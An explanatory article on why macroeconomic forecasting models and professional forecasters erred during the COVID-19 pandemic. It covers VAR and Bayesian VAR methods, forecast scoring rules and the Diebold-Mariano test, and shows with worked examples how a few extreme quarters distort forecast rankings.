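# Why macroeconomic forecasting models broke down in the COVID-19 pandemic, and how to make them robust

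## The forecasts, the models and how they are scored

Macroeconomic forecasters predict economy-wide quantities such as unemployment, inflation, output and interest rates, usually from the current quarter to two or three years ahead. Most combine statistical models fitted to past data with their own judgement, though some use only one of the two. In 2020 and 2021, as the COVID-19 pandemic closed and then reopened much of the world economy, many standard models produced errors far larger than any previously on record. The extreme data also distorted the models' estimates, and the ranking of forecasters changed. Explaining this requires knowing what the models compute, what data were available, and how economists score the forecasts.

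### Who forecasts, and why

Central banks have the most pressing need for forecasts because interest rates affect prices and jobs only after long and variable lags, so a bank that waits for inflation to appear will act too late. Binder and Sekkel (2023), in *Central Bank Forecasting*, reviewed practice at the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada. All four publish forecasts four times a year and combine several models with expert judgement. Federal Reserve staff prepare a forecast before each of the eight yearly policy meetings, and the public sees it five years later. Many of these forecasts are "projections", which assume a path for interest rates, so an error can come from that assumption as well as from the model.

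Firms also need inflation forecasts to set their prices, and financial institutions need them to work out the real return on an investment (Rossi, 2021, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*).

### The models

The simplest serious model is the autoregression (AR), which forecasts a series from its own past values:

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is, say, the unemployment rate in month $t$, the $\phi$'s are coefficients estimated from history, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the shock, the part the past does not predict. With one lag and no constant, the forecast $h$ months ahead is $\phi^h y_t$. Suppose $\phi = 0.9$ and the series is 10 points above normal. The forecast is then 9 points above normal next month, 8.1 the month after and 2.8 a year out. With $\phi = 1$, the model is a random walk and the forecast is no change. ARs are easy to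 estimate and surprisingly hard to beat, so economists often use them as the benchmark, the simple forecast they compare others against. The historical mean is another common benchmark.

A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for several series at once, so that past interest rates can help to forecast unemployment and the other way round:

$$y_t = \Pi_0 + \Pi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \Pi_p y_{t-p} + v_t, \qquad v_t \sim N(0, \Sigma)$$

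Now $y_t$ is a list of $N$ variables, each $\Pi_i$ (for $i \geq 1$) is an $N \times N$ table of coefficients, and $\Sigma$ gives the usual size of the shocks and how they move together. $\Sigma$ has no direct effect on the central forecast but sets the width of the uncertainty band around it.

*Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) uses a model with 16 monthly variables and 12 lags, which has 193 coefficients per equation and 3,088 in all, to be estimated from 745 months of data. A model this large will fit a lot of noise and forecast badly if it is estimated by ordinary least squares.

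The usual remedy is a Bayesian VAR (BVAR), which pulls the coefficients towards simple values by means of a prior, a statement of what is plausible before one looks at the data. This pulling is called shrinkage. The standard choice is the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman and colleagues developed in the early 1980s. It is centred on a random walk for every variable: the coefficient on a variable's own last value is 1 and all the others are 0. (For series that enter as growth rates, forecasters often centre everything on 0.) For a single coefficient with known variances, the result is a weighted average,

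$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\hat\phi / s^2 + \phi_0/\tau^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the least-squares estimate, $s$ its standard error, $\phi_0$ the prior value and $\tau$ the looseness of the prior. Take $\hat\phi = 0.6$ with $s = 0.2$, and a prior of 1 with $\tau = 0.1$. The weights are 25 and 100, and the estimate comes out at 0.92. Noisy estimates move a long way towards the prior, while precise ones hardly move.

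GDP is published quarterly and most other series monthly. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, handle this with a monthly VAR that treats monthly GDP as unobserved and the published quarterly figure as its three-month average. Their model has eleven variables, six lags and a Minnesota prior.

A dynamic factor model economises in a different way. It rests on the idea that a few common forces drive many series:

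$$x_{i,t} = \lambda_i f_t + e_{i,t}, \qquad f_t = a f_{t-1} + u_t$$

In a dynamic factor model, each series $x_i$ responds with its own strength $\lambda_i$ to a hidden factor $f_t$, roughly the state of the business cycle, and has its own noise $e_{i,t}$. The factor follows an AR. With a hundred series, the modeller estimates a hundred $\lambda$'s instead of ten thousand cross-effects per lag. These models are popular for "nowcasting", which means estimating the current quarter's figure before the official one is published.

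### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

Forecasts from these models can be compared with those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a panel of people who work at banks, consultancies and universities and may use any model, or none. The survey began in the last quarter of 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast of 32 panellists for that quarter's unemployment rate was 4.2%. Panellists also assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes, such as ten ranges for unemployment. The ECB runs a euro area survey of the same name, last published in October 2026 (ECB, 2026).

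According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the survey's questionnaire goes out near the end of the quarter's first month, on the day the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP, and answers are due about ten days later. The government normally publishes its monthly jobs report between those dates, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021) includes that report in the information panellists have when they answer.

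This advantage is small in an ordinary quarter but was very large in the second quarter of 2020. A model run on 30 April had the March unemployment rate, 4.4%, as its latest reading. The April rate, 14.7%, came out on 8 May, before the survey's deadline around the middle of the month. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that news about the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate matters more than any other release when these forecasters revise their short-term forecasts.

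### Testing a forecaster fairly

A forecast's origin is the date it is made, together with the data available then. Its horizon is the time from that date to the period being forecast. Comparing forecasts with different origins can unfairly favour either one. Schorfheide and Song's end-of-April forecasts are at a disadvantage to the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). Their end-of-June forecasts have to be compared with the same quarter's SPF, but they use jobs data that no SPF panellist had seen.

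Data also change after publication. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated that payroll employment fell by 701,000 jobs in March 2020, and a month later revised the fall to 881,000. A test on today's revised data therefore gives a model figures that nobody had at the time. Careful studies use real-time data, the "vintage" that the statistical agency had published by each forecast origin. Some hindsight remains even then, because a researcher who designs a model in 2022 and runs it on the vintages of 2020 knows how 2020 turned out, and may unintentionally have chosen a specification that copes with it. This is less of a concern for Schorfheide and Song, who posted their forecasts online every month from April 2020 to August 2021.

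Forecasting models are usually tested out of sample, over many periods. The researcher picks an origin, estimates the model only on data up to that date, makes a forecast and records the error once the outcome is known. The researcher then moves the origin forward one period and repeats these steps. The estimation sample either grows at each step (an expanding window) or keeps a fixed length by dropping its oldest observations (a rolling window). A rolling window adapts faster if the economy changes, but gives noisier estimates. Rossi defends out-of-sample testing as a protection against overfitting and against data snooping, which is trying specifications until one happens to fit.

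### Scores for point forecasts

A point forecast is a single number, and its error is the outcome minus the forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat y_t$. A loss function turns the error into a penalty. The common ones are squared loss, $e_t^2$, and absolute loss, $|e_t|$. Squared loss penalizes an error of 10 points a hundred times as much as an error of 1 point, while absolute loss penalizes it ten times as much, so the choice between them matters most when errors are very large.

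Averaging squared loss over $P$ forecasts gives the mean squared forecast error,

$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=1}^{P} e_t^2$$

and its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the variable. Most papers report a relative MSFE, the model's MSFE divided by the benchmark's, so that 0.90 means a 10% improvement. Some report the ratio of RMSEs instead, where the same improvement shows up as 0.95. It pays to check which.

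### Scores for density forecasts

A density forecast is a whole probability distribution, and scoring it means asking how much probability it placed on or near what happened. The log score is the logarithm of the forecast density $p$ at the outcome, $\log p(y)$, and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

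$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2 dz = E|X - y| - \tfrac12 E|X - X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number the CRPS is just the absolute error.

The log score and the CRPS treat extreme outcomes very differently. US unemployment jumped by 10.3 percentage points in April 2020. Suppose a forecaster had predicted the change using a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The log score would be about −1,325 and the CRPS about 10.2. With the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, the log score would improve to about −15, while the CRPS would improve only to about 9.2. In such a month, the log score depends almost entirely on whether the forecaster allowed for an extreme change, while the CRPS depends mostly on how far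 the centre of the forecast was from the outcome, which is about ten points in both cases.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

One forecaster may have a lower average loss than another by luck. The standard check comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. It works on the loss differential, the loss of one forecast minus the loss of the other in the same period, $d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t})$. If the two are equally accurate, $d_t$ averages zero in the long run. The statistic is

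$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat S / P}}, \qquad \hat S = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1} \hat\gamma_k$$

where $\bar d$ is the average differential, $\hat\gamma_0$ its variance and $\hat\gamma_k$ its covariance with its own value $k$ periods earlier. The covariances are there because forecasts at horizon $h$ overlap: a shock in June spoils every forecast made in the months before it. In large samples $DM$ follows a standard normal distribution under equal accuracy, so a value beyond ±1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. With 40 forecasts, $\bar d = 0.05$ and $\hat S = 0.04$, it comes to 1.58, and the apparent winner has not shown much.

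The test is appealing because it works with almost any loss function and allows forecast errors to be non-normal, biased and correlated. Diebold later complained, in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, that economists were using it to choose between models, for which better full-sample methods exist, when its purpose was to compare forecasts. The more serious problem for the pandemic is that the normal approximation needs a reasonably long run of loss differentials with a stable mean and variance. Schorfheide and Song had six quarters of SPF forecasts to compare with their own, and sensibly drew graphs instead of computing summary statistics. Carriero and colleagues likewise judged the pandemic sample too short for meaningful inference about average accuracy.

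### What happened in April 2020

The BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2020) reported that unemployment rose by 10.3 percentage points in one month, to 14.7%. Both the rise and the level were records in a series that begins in 1948. Payroll employment fell by 20.5 million, the largest fall in a series that begins in 1939. Carriero and colleagues put the drop at about 15%, nearly 16 times the previous record monthly fall. If their figure is a change in logarithms, as is usual in such models, the percentage fall is nearer 14%. GDP fell by 9.4% in the second quarter, which by Schorfheide and Song's figures is about eleven times the historical standard deviation of quarterly growth.

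Even these numbers are unreliable. Interviewers recorded many people as employed but absent from work although their workplaces had closed, and BLS estimated that counting them as unemployed would have raised the unemployment rate by almost 5 percentage points.

The pattern of the changes was as unusual as their size. Real personal income rose by about 12% in the same month, three times its previous record, because the government sent out emergency payments. A VAR could not have captured this combination of mass job loss and surging income from earlier recessions.

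### Outlier, volatility or break

What should a modeller do with such a month? It depends on what the month was, and there are three candidates. A one-lag model is enough to tell them apart:

$$y_t = \phi y_{t-1} + \sigma_t \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ has variance 1, so that $\sigma_t$ is the typical size of a shock at time $t$.

If the pandemic was an outlier, $\sigma_t$ was very large for one or a few months and then returned to normal, and $\phi$ did not change. In that case, the economy suffered a very large shock but works as it did before.

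If it was a temporary rise in volatility, $\phi$ again stayed the same, but $\sigma_t$ remained high for a year or more before subsiding. Economists commonly model such changes with stochastic volatility (SV), in which the logarithm of the variance follows a random walk, $\log \sigma_t^2 = \log \sigma_{t-1}^2 + \eta_t$. Because a random walk does not tend to return to an earlier level, an SV model projects today's volatility indefinitely into the future, which works reasonably well for slow changes but poorly for a spike.

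If it was a structural break, $\phi$ itself changed, or the constant did, and the change lasted.

The practical difference lies in how much each observation should count. Weighted least squares makes this explicit:

$$\hat\phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, y_{t-1} y_t}{\sum_t w_t\, y_{t-1}^2}$$

Ordinary least squares sets every weight $w_t$ to 1. When $\sigma_t$ varies and $\phi$ does not, the efficient weight is $1/\sigma_t^2$, so a month with shocks ten times the usual size gets a hundredth of the weight of a normal month. For an outlier of pandemic size, the weight is so close to zero that the month can simply be deleted, and the forecast bands for later months should return to their old width. For a longer spell of volatility, the observations should stay in the sample with reduced weight, and the bands should stay wide until the spell ends. After a structural break, only the newest observations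 carry information about the new $\phi$, so the older data should get less weight.

In the spring of 2020 there was too little data to tell the three apart, since one or two extreme months are compatible with all of them. Schorfheide and Song acknowledge that leaving out the pandemic months makes sense if the shock was merely very large, but is a mistake if it changed how the economy works. They assumed the former, as did Carriero and colleagues, who describe the extreme observations as transient and infrequent bursts of volatility. The right assumption may differ between variables, and between 2020 and 2021.

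Finding a break in a model's parameters would not by itself show which forecast to trust, either. Rossi stresses that such breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasting performance to change. A model with stable coefficients will forecast worse when shocks grow, and a coefficient can shift without much harm to the forecasts if the variable it multiplies barely moves. She advises tracking forecasting performance over time and preferring local measures to a single average over the whole sample.

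## How forecasts made in 2020 and 2021 turned out

To track forecasting performance over time, as Rossi advises, one needs forecasts that nobody could adjust afterwards. Schorfheide and Song left such a record in the forecasts they posted each month. They kept their VAR as it had been before the pandemic, except that they ended the estimation sample in January 2020, and later compared its forecasts with the SPF medians. (They also tried other ways of treating the pandemic months, which by 2021 gave mostly similar central forecasts.)

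Because the estimation sample ended before the collapse of April 2020, the collapse could not change the model's estimated relations between the variables, but it did set the level from which later forecasts started. Each month the forecasters used a Kalman filter to infer unobserved values, such as monthly GDP, from the published series up to the latest data. They then simulated all eleven variables forward from there.

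The comparison covers only 17 forecast origins and six survey rounds, so it was judged from graphs rather than tests. Mostly the same surprises affect neighbouring forecasts, so the 17 origins provide far fewer than 17 independent trials. The outcomes come from the data available in August 2021, so a July 2020 forecast could be checked over about a year, but a December 2020 forecast only to the middle of 2021. The finding that the model was "at par" with the survey applies to this one episode.

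### Unemployment and output in the spring of 2020

The 37 panellists in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) gave median forecasts of 3.5% unemployment and 2.1% annualized GDP growth for the second quarter. On average, they put the chance that GDP would shrink that quarter at 14.9%.

At the end of April, the forecast from Schorfheide and Song's model was not much closer. In its latest monthly data, for March, industrial production had fallen by 3.9% and unemployment had risen by 0.9 points. First-quarter GDP had fallen by 1.3%, about one and a half times its usual quarterly variation. These figures were typical of an ordinary recession, and so was the model's second-quarter forecast of 5.2% unemployment and a 2.8% fall in GDP. Unemployment actually reached 13.1%, and GDP fell by 9.4%. The model also had April's stock prices and interest rates,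 but these did not help much.

The survey panel could use the April jobs report, since answers came in until 12 May, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Sharply Lower Growth in the Current Quarter, Followed by Recovery* (2020). Panellists also knew that much of the country was under lockdown, which no series in the VAR measured directly. Their median forecast was for GDP to fall at an annual rate of 32.2%, or about 9.3% over the quarter, which was very close to the actual fall.

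The survey's forecasters overestimated unemployment, with a median forecast of 16.1% for the quarter. They knew that April's rate was 14.7%, so their forecast implies that they expected about 16.8% in May and June. The actual rate for those two months averaged a little over 12%. The survey's forecast for the quarter was therefore 3 points too high, while the model's was 8 points too low. Under squared loss, the model's penalty for this one quarter is about seven times the survey's.

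Only the survey had the April figure, so this comparison is weak evidence about the quality of either method. The May forecasts are more informative, because by 31 May the model also had the April unemployment rate, along with April's industrial production, consumption and prices, most of which came out after the survey had closed. The model's forecasts were now far too pessimistic. It predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, and that unemployment would stay above 13%. The survey panel, with less data, expected unemployment to fall to 8.8% by the second quarter of 2021. It actually fell below 6%, and GDP returned to its level of late 2019. The model's June forecasts were only slightly better.

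A one-lag autoregression gives an idea of how far apart these forecasts were. In April 2020 unemployment stood 11.2 points above its earlier level of 3.5%. For it to be above 13% twenty months later, at least 85% of that gap has to survive, which takes a monthly $\phi$ of about 0.992:

$$0.992^{20} \approx 0.85$$

With that $\phi$, half of a shock remains after seven years. The survey's path corresponds to a $\phi$ of about 0.94 and a half-life of one year. The actual rate in the third quarter of 2021 was 5.1%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Project Slower Growth with Lower Unemployment* (2021). That rate corresponds to a $\phi$ of about 0.89 and a half-life of less than six months. The survey's forecasters were also too pessimistic, but by much less.

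The model's extreme persistence was consistent with past data. Since 1964, its series had behaved much like random walks, and the economy had recovered slowly from recessions. *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent* (Ho, 2021) explains that the spring of 2020 was different because a large share of the newly unemployed were on temporary layoff, which made the initial jump in unemployment less persistent than earlier ones. None of the model's eleven series distinguishes temporary layoffs from permanent job losses.

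Ho reviews another model that went wrong in the same way as Schorfheide and Song's. Primiceri and Tambalotti made forecasts in April 2020 with a VAR that included a separate pandemic shock. They assumed that this shock would spread through the economy as ordinary business cycle shocks do, and that the pandemic would be nearly over by January 2021. The second assumption was too optimistic, yet unemployment and consumption still recovered faster than the forecasts' 95% bands allowed.

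Some institutions stopped publishing their usual forecasts. The Federal Reserve's policymakers cancelled their March 2020 projections, and in April the Bank of Canada published scenarios for the course of the pandemic instead of a forecast, as Binder and Sekkel report. In June, the Philadelphia Fed's *Using rules for benchmarking* (2020) replaced the results of the bank's own econometric model with forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the policymakers' new projections.

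Professional forecasters also kept expecting a slow recovery after the May jobs report showed a surprise improvement. The analysts in Bloomberg's *Economists Still Expect a Slow Decline in U.S. Unemployment Rate* (2020) cut their median unemployment forecast for the second quarter by 2.7 points, to 13.4%, but cut their forecast for the end of 2021 by only 0.4 points, to 7%.

### Unemployment and output from July 2020

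From the end of July, Schorfheide and Song's model did much better. Its median forecast showed GDP and industrial production regaining their late-2019 levels in the second half of 2021. The survey's GDP path was 3% to 5% lower and further from the outcome. The model's October and December forecasts of GDP and industrial production were also accurate, and by then the gap between the model and the survey had narrowed.

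The model also did well on series that had moved in unprecedented ways. Its consumption forecast for the last quarter of 2020 was almost exactly right. In 2021 consumption grew faster than the model's central forecast but mostly stayed within the 90% bands. The model predicted that investment would be about 10% above its late-2019 level by the end of 2021. Its forecasts of investment and hours worked were on track up to the end of the available data.

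The model forecast unemployment less well. Its July forecast was too high, and the actual rate fell below the 90% band. The survey's forecasts in the third and fourth quarters were slightly lower than the model's July and October forecasts, and so slightly better. The model's unemployment forecast became very accurate only in December, but comparing it with the survey's is unfair to the panellists, who had answered in early November.

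The model's forecasts went from very bad to good in two months, although its coefficients stayed the same. Schorfheide and Song point out that many commentators had expected a short recession and a quick rebound once restrictions ended. Governments lifted the restrictions only gradually, and the economic effects lasted, as the historical data in the model suggested they would. This explains only part of the improvement, because expecting lasting effects had also made the model much too pessimistic in May. The starting point had probably changed more than the economy's persistence. By the end of July the model had data for May and June, when many people had gone back to work. The remaining slump was smaller and more like those in the model's sample, though unemployment still fell faster than forecast.

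The survey panel was too pessimistic in August, even though it was halfway through the quarter and had two more weeks of news than the model. The Philadelphia Fed's *Higher Growth in the Current Quarter* (2020) reported a median forecast of $20.4 trillion for third-quarter GDP in current dollars, almost 4% below the first official figure of $21.2 trillion. The panel also forecast 10.0% unemployment for the quarter, but the rate turned out to be 8.8%.

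The panel expected unemployment to be 7.8% a year later, in the third quarter of 2021, which was 2.7 points above the eventual figure. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Slower Near-Term Growth but Brighter Outlook for Employment* (2020), published in November, the panel cut its median forecast for the fourth quarter of 2020 from 9.5% to 7.0% in a single round. It also cut its forecast for the third quarter of 2021 to 6.1%, still a point too high.

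In the second quarter, the panel forecast much better than the mechanical model because it knew about the lockdowns and temporary layoffs. In the third quarter, the panel's judgement made its GDP forecasts too cautious, and the model, which started from the latest data, did better.

### Inflation

The spring of 2020 was a much smaller problem for inflation forecasts. The model's April forecast for the second quarter roughly matched the survey's median, which had consumer prices (CPI) falling at an annual rate of 2.6%. For later quarters, the model's forecasts stayed near zero, while the survey panel expected inflation to return to 2% by early 2021 and was right that it would rise.

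By the autumn of 2020, Schorfheide and Song's model and the survey no longer disagreed. Both forecast inflation of around 2% throughout 2021. They predicted the slowdown at the end of 2020 but missed the rise in inflation that followed. The model's December forecast was almost the same as the survey's, although it used two more months of data.

If anything, professional forecasters had been worried that inflation would be too low. In August 2020 their median forecast of average CPI inflation over the next ten years fell to 2.03%, the lowest in the history of the Philadelphia Fed's survey. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021) gave a median forecast of 2.2% for inflation over the course of 2021. Three months later, when prices were already rising fast, the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021) forecast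 inflation of 3.2% for that quarter and 2.4% by the end of the year.

The table gives the survey medians for 2021 and 2022, by survey date. Unemployment is the annual average. Inflation is the change in the CPI from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next.

| Survey | Unemployment, 2021 (%) | CPI inflation, 2021 (%) | CPI inflation, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
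| May 2020 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| August 2020 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| November 2020 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| February 2021 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| May 2021 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| August 2021 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| November 2021 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

Between February and November 2021, the inflation forecast for 2021 rose by 3.6 points, mostly because panellists were adding up price rises that had already happened. The forecast for 2022 rose by only half a point, as panellists thought the surge was a one-off that would barely affect inflation the following year. Inflation was 6.7% in 2021 and 7.1% in 2022.

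The May 2020 forecast of average unemployment in 2021 was 2.7 percentage points too high, but by February 2021 the forecast was only half a point too high. The forecasts of 2022 inflation hardly improved, because the panel responded to each new surprise by revising its view of the present but not its view of the future.

Clements (2024), in *Survey respondents' inflation forecasts and the COVID period*, looked at how individual panellists arrived at such forecasts. He started from the Phillips curve, the idea that inflation is higher when unemployment is low. For each panellist $j$ with at least 20 responses before 2020 and at least four in 2020 to 2022, he estimated

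$$E_{j,t}\pi_{t+h} = \zeta_j + \beta_{b,j} E_{j,t}\pi_{t+h-1} + \beta_{f,j} E_{j,t}\pi_{t+h+1} + \gamma_j E_{j,t}u_{t+h} + e_{j,t,h}$$

Apart from the constant $\zeta_j$ and the error, the equation contains only the panellist's own forecasts and their coefficients. Panellist $j$ predicts an inflation rate of $E_{j,t}\pi_{t+h}$ and an unemployment rate of $E_{j,t}u_{t+h}$ for $h$ quarters ahead. A clearly negative $\gamma_j$ means that the panellist's forecasts look as if they came from a Phillips curve, though Clements cannot tell whether the panellist actually used one.

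Clements then asked how well each panellist's pre-2020 equation described the same person's forecasts in the pandemic. He divided the typical gap between the two by the typical gap before 2020. The median ratio was 1.6 for current-quarter forecasts and 1.35 for forecasts three quarters ahead, compared with 0.7 and 0.89 in a similar exercise for 2017 to 2019. Panellists therefore departed from their old patterns more than usual. But those whose forecasts had fitted a Phillips curve closely before 2020 tended to stay closer to it afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.57 for the current quarter and 0.47 for three quarters ahead. Clements finds no sign that panellists abandoned the Phillips curve altogether.

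Clements compares the panel's inflation forecasts with a simpler rule that Atkeson and Ohanian proposed in 2001, which forecasts inflation as the average of the last four quarterly rates. In 2020 to 2022, the median panellist's RMSE was 25% lower than the rule's for the current quarter, but 10% higher for one quarter ahead and 9% higher for two quarters ahead. The panel's median forecasts for three quarters ahead stayed close to 2% for almost the whole period, while the rule's forecasts rose during 2021 simply because actual inflation had risen.

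Clements concludes that panellists would have been more accurate had they switched to the simple rule. Three years of data are too few to show that this holds generally, because a rule that follows inflation with a lag does well when inflation rises and stays high, but badly when inflation falls back quickly, as the panel expected it to. The rule's advantage at three quarters ahead was also only 2%, compared with 6% in 2017 to 2019.

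Forecasters in the euro area made the same mistake. The ECB surveyed 66 of them in January 2021, and their average inflation forecasts were 0.9% for 2021, 1.3% for 2022 and 1.5% for 2023. They thought weak demand would outweigh supply problems, and they expected oil to cost about $52 a barrel in 2021 and $57 by 2023. In the ECB's July survey, the average inflation forecast was 1.9% for 2021 and 1.5% for each of the following two years. Inflation was 2.6% in 2021 and 8.4% in 2022, when oil averaged about $100 a barrel.

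Central banks did no better. Binder and Sekkel compare the inflation forecasts of the Federal Reserve, the ECB, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada, and find the same pattern as in the table above for all four. Through much of 2021, the banks raised their forecasts for that year but barely changed those for 2022. They raised the 2022 forecasts substantially only at the end of 2021 and, above all, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In August 2021 the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, still thought high inflation was likely to be temporary. In November he told the Senate that it was time to retire the word "transitory".

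Staff at two of the banks later reviewed these errors. ECB staff found that their inflation projections had been more accurate up to the second quarter of 2021 than during the global financial crisis. They attributed later errors to energy prices, the reopening of the economy and supply bottlenecks, and recommended assessing the energy market in more detail. Kryvtsov and colleagues, writing about Canada, called for models that allow for accelerating inflation and a nonlinear Phillips curve.

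The ECB diagnosis is mainly about large external shocks, and the Canadian one about how the economy responds to them. Some evidence favours the Canadian diagnosis. Clements cites work by Cerrato and Gitti, which finds that the US Phillips curve went flat during the pandemic and became much steeper from March 2021. If that is right, a modeller who discounts the 2021 inflation data as outliers discards the observations that show the change in slope.

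### Interest rates

Throughout the second half of 2020, Schorfheide and Song's model forecast that the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's policy rate, would rise from its lower bound near zero. The rate stayed there through the end of their data, and almost any professional could have avoided the error. They do not explain it, but the likely cause is that the rate had been well above zero for most of the time since 1964, when the model's data begin, and a linear VAR has no term for a central bank's intention to keep the rate at its lower bound.

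Survey panellists forecast the three-month Treasury bill rate, which moves closely with the Federal Reserve's policy rate. In November 2020 their median forecast for the third quarter of 2021 was 0.13%, and the outcome was 0.05%. The panellists could read the policymakers' own interest rate projections, which the Federal Reserve has published since 2012.

The model forecast ten-year Treasury yields better than the survey did at all three forecast origins that Schorfheide and Song plot for late 2020. Its July forecast followed the actual path, and its October and December forecasts were slightly too low. The survey's forecasts were lower still. In August 2020 panellists expected the yield to average 0.9% in 2021, and in November they expected 1.0%. A year later they put the 2021 average at 1.5%. The Philadelphia Fed's twice-yearly Livingston Survey had a similar miss. Its forecast of the yield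 at the end of June 2021 rose from 1.00% in December 2020 to 1.70% in June 2021.

The success on long yields and the failure on the policy rate may have the same cause. A model that tends to forecast a rise when interest rates are low will be right about whichever rate happens to rise. Three forecast origins are too few to distinguish this tendency from real forecasting skill.

The survey's forecasts of short rates did not stay accurate either. In May 2020 the median forecast for the average bill rate in 2022 was 0.60%. By November 2021, with inflation already high, it had fallen to 0.16%. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and the bill rate averaged about 2% that year. In the euro area, the median respondent to the ECB's January 2021 survey expected the main policy rate to stay at 0% until at least 2023, and only 3 of 51 expected any increase in 2022. The ECB raised the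 rate in July 2022, and it was 2.5% by the end of that year.

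## How a few extreme quarters decide which model ranks first

A handful of the forecasts of 2020 and 2021 were off by several percentage points, and many more were off by a few tenths. Ranking forecasters requires averaging these errors, so the ranking can depend on one or two quarters.

### A worked example

Suppose that two models forecast GDP growth over 40 quarters. In 39 of them, model A misses by 0.5 percentage points and model B by 0.6. In the last quarter a pandemic arrives, and A misses by 8 points and B by 6. The mean squared forecast errors are

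$$\text{MSFE}_A = \frac{39 \times 0.5^2 + 8^2}{40} = 1.84, \qquad \text{MSFE}_B = \frac{39 \times 0.6^2 + 6^2}{40} = 1.25$$

B wins easily, although A was more accurate in 39 quarters out of 40. On mean absolute error A wins, with 0.69 against 0.74.

Squaring turns an error of 8 into 64 and an error of 0.5 into 0.25. Model A's one bad quarter therefore counts as much as 256 ordinary quarters, or 64 years of forecasts. Under absolute loss, it counts as much as 16 ordinary quarters, or four years.

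It also helps to write the difference between two squared errors as a product:

$$a^2 - b^2 = (a - b)(a + b)$$

Under squared loss, the difference between two models' losses in a quarter is the gap between their errors multiplied by the sum of their errors. In an ordinary quarter this gives A a lead of 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11. In the last quarter it gives B a lead of 2 × 14 = 28. A's accumulated lead after 39 quarters is 4.29, and A would lose it by missing the last quarter by 6.4 points to B's 6. Under absolute loss, A could miss by almost 9.9 points and still rank first. Taking the square root to get the RMSE doesn't change the ranking.

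### The Diebold-Mariano statistic when one quarter dominates

Is B's win statistically significant? The loss differentials (A's squared error minus B's) are −0.11 in 39 quarters and 28 in the last. Their mean is 0.593 and their standard deviation 4.44. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts there are no covariances to add, so

$$DM = \frac{0.593}{4.44/\sqrt{40}} = 0.84$$

This is well short of 1.96, and a worse crisis would not raise the statistic much. If the last errors were 80 and 60 points, B's lead in that quarter would be a hundred times as large, but the statistic would rise only to 1.00.

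To see why, take a sample of $T$ differentials in which one equals $D$ and the rest are so small by comparison that they can count as zero. The mean is $D/T$. The sample variance is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\left(D^2 - \frac{D^2}{T}\right) = \frac{D^2}{T}$$

so the standard error of the mean is $\sqrt{D^2/T^2} = |D|/T$, and

$$DM = \frac{D/T}{|D|/T} = \pm 1$$

The size of $D$ cancels out. A huge differential raises the average and the estimated uncertainty about the average in the same proportion.

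*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) proves that the limit also holds when the test includes covariances. In the theorem, the dominant differential grows in proportion to $T^a$. The statistic tends to 1 in absolute value if $a$ is above one half. When $a$ is smaller than that, the extreme quarter stops mattering in large samples and the usual normal distribution applies. The dividing line is the square root of $T$ because the sum of ordinary random differentials grows at that rate.

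One quarter alone cannot prove a forecaster superior, but the pandemic quarter also hides the evidence from all the other quarters. Suppose that the 39 ordinary differentials in the example vary around −0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Without the pandemic quarter, the statistic would be −3.4, which is strong evidence for A, but with that quarter included, the statistic no longer provides this evidence.

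Iacone and colleagues found the same thing in real forecasts. They compared the median SPF forecast of current-quarter nominal GDP with a naive forecast of no growth, which is easy to beat because nominal GDP nearly always grows. For 2000 to 2019 the test statistic was −7.27, strongly in the survey's favour. When they added the first three quarters of 2020, it shrank to −1.92, just short of significance at a critical value of 2.03. Yet the survey's relative accuracy had improved, as its RMSE had fallen from 22% of the naive forecast's to 16%. A rolling version of the test, which is designed to detect changes in relative performance over time, also ceased to be significant.

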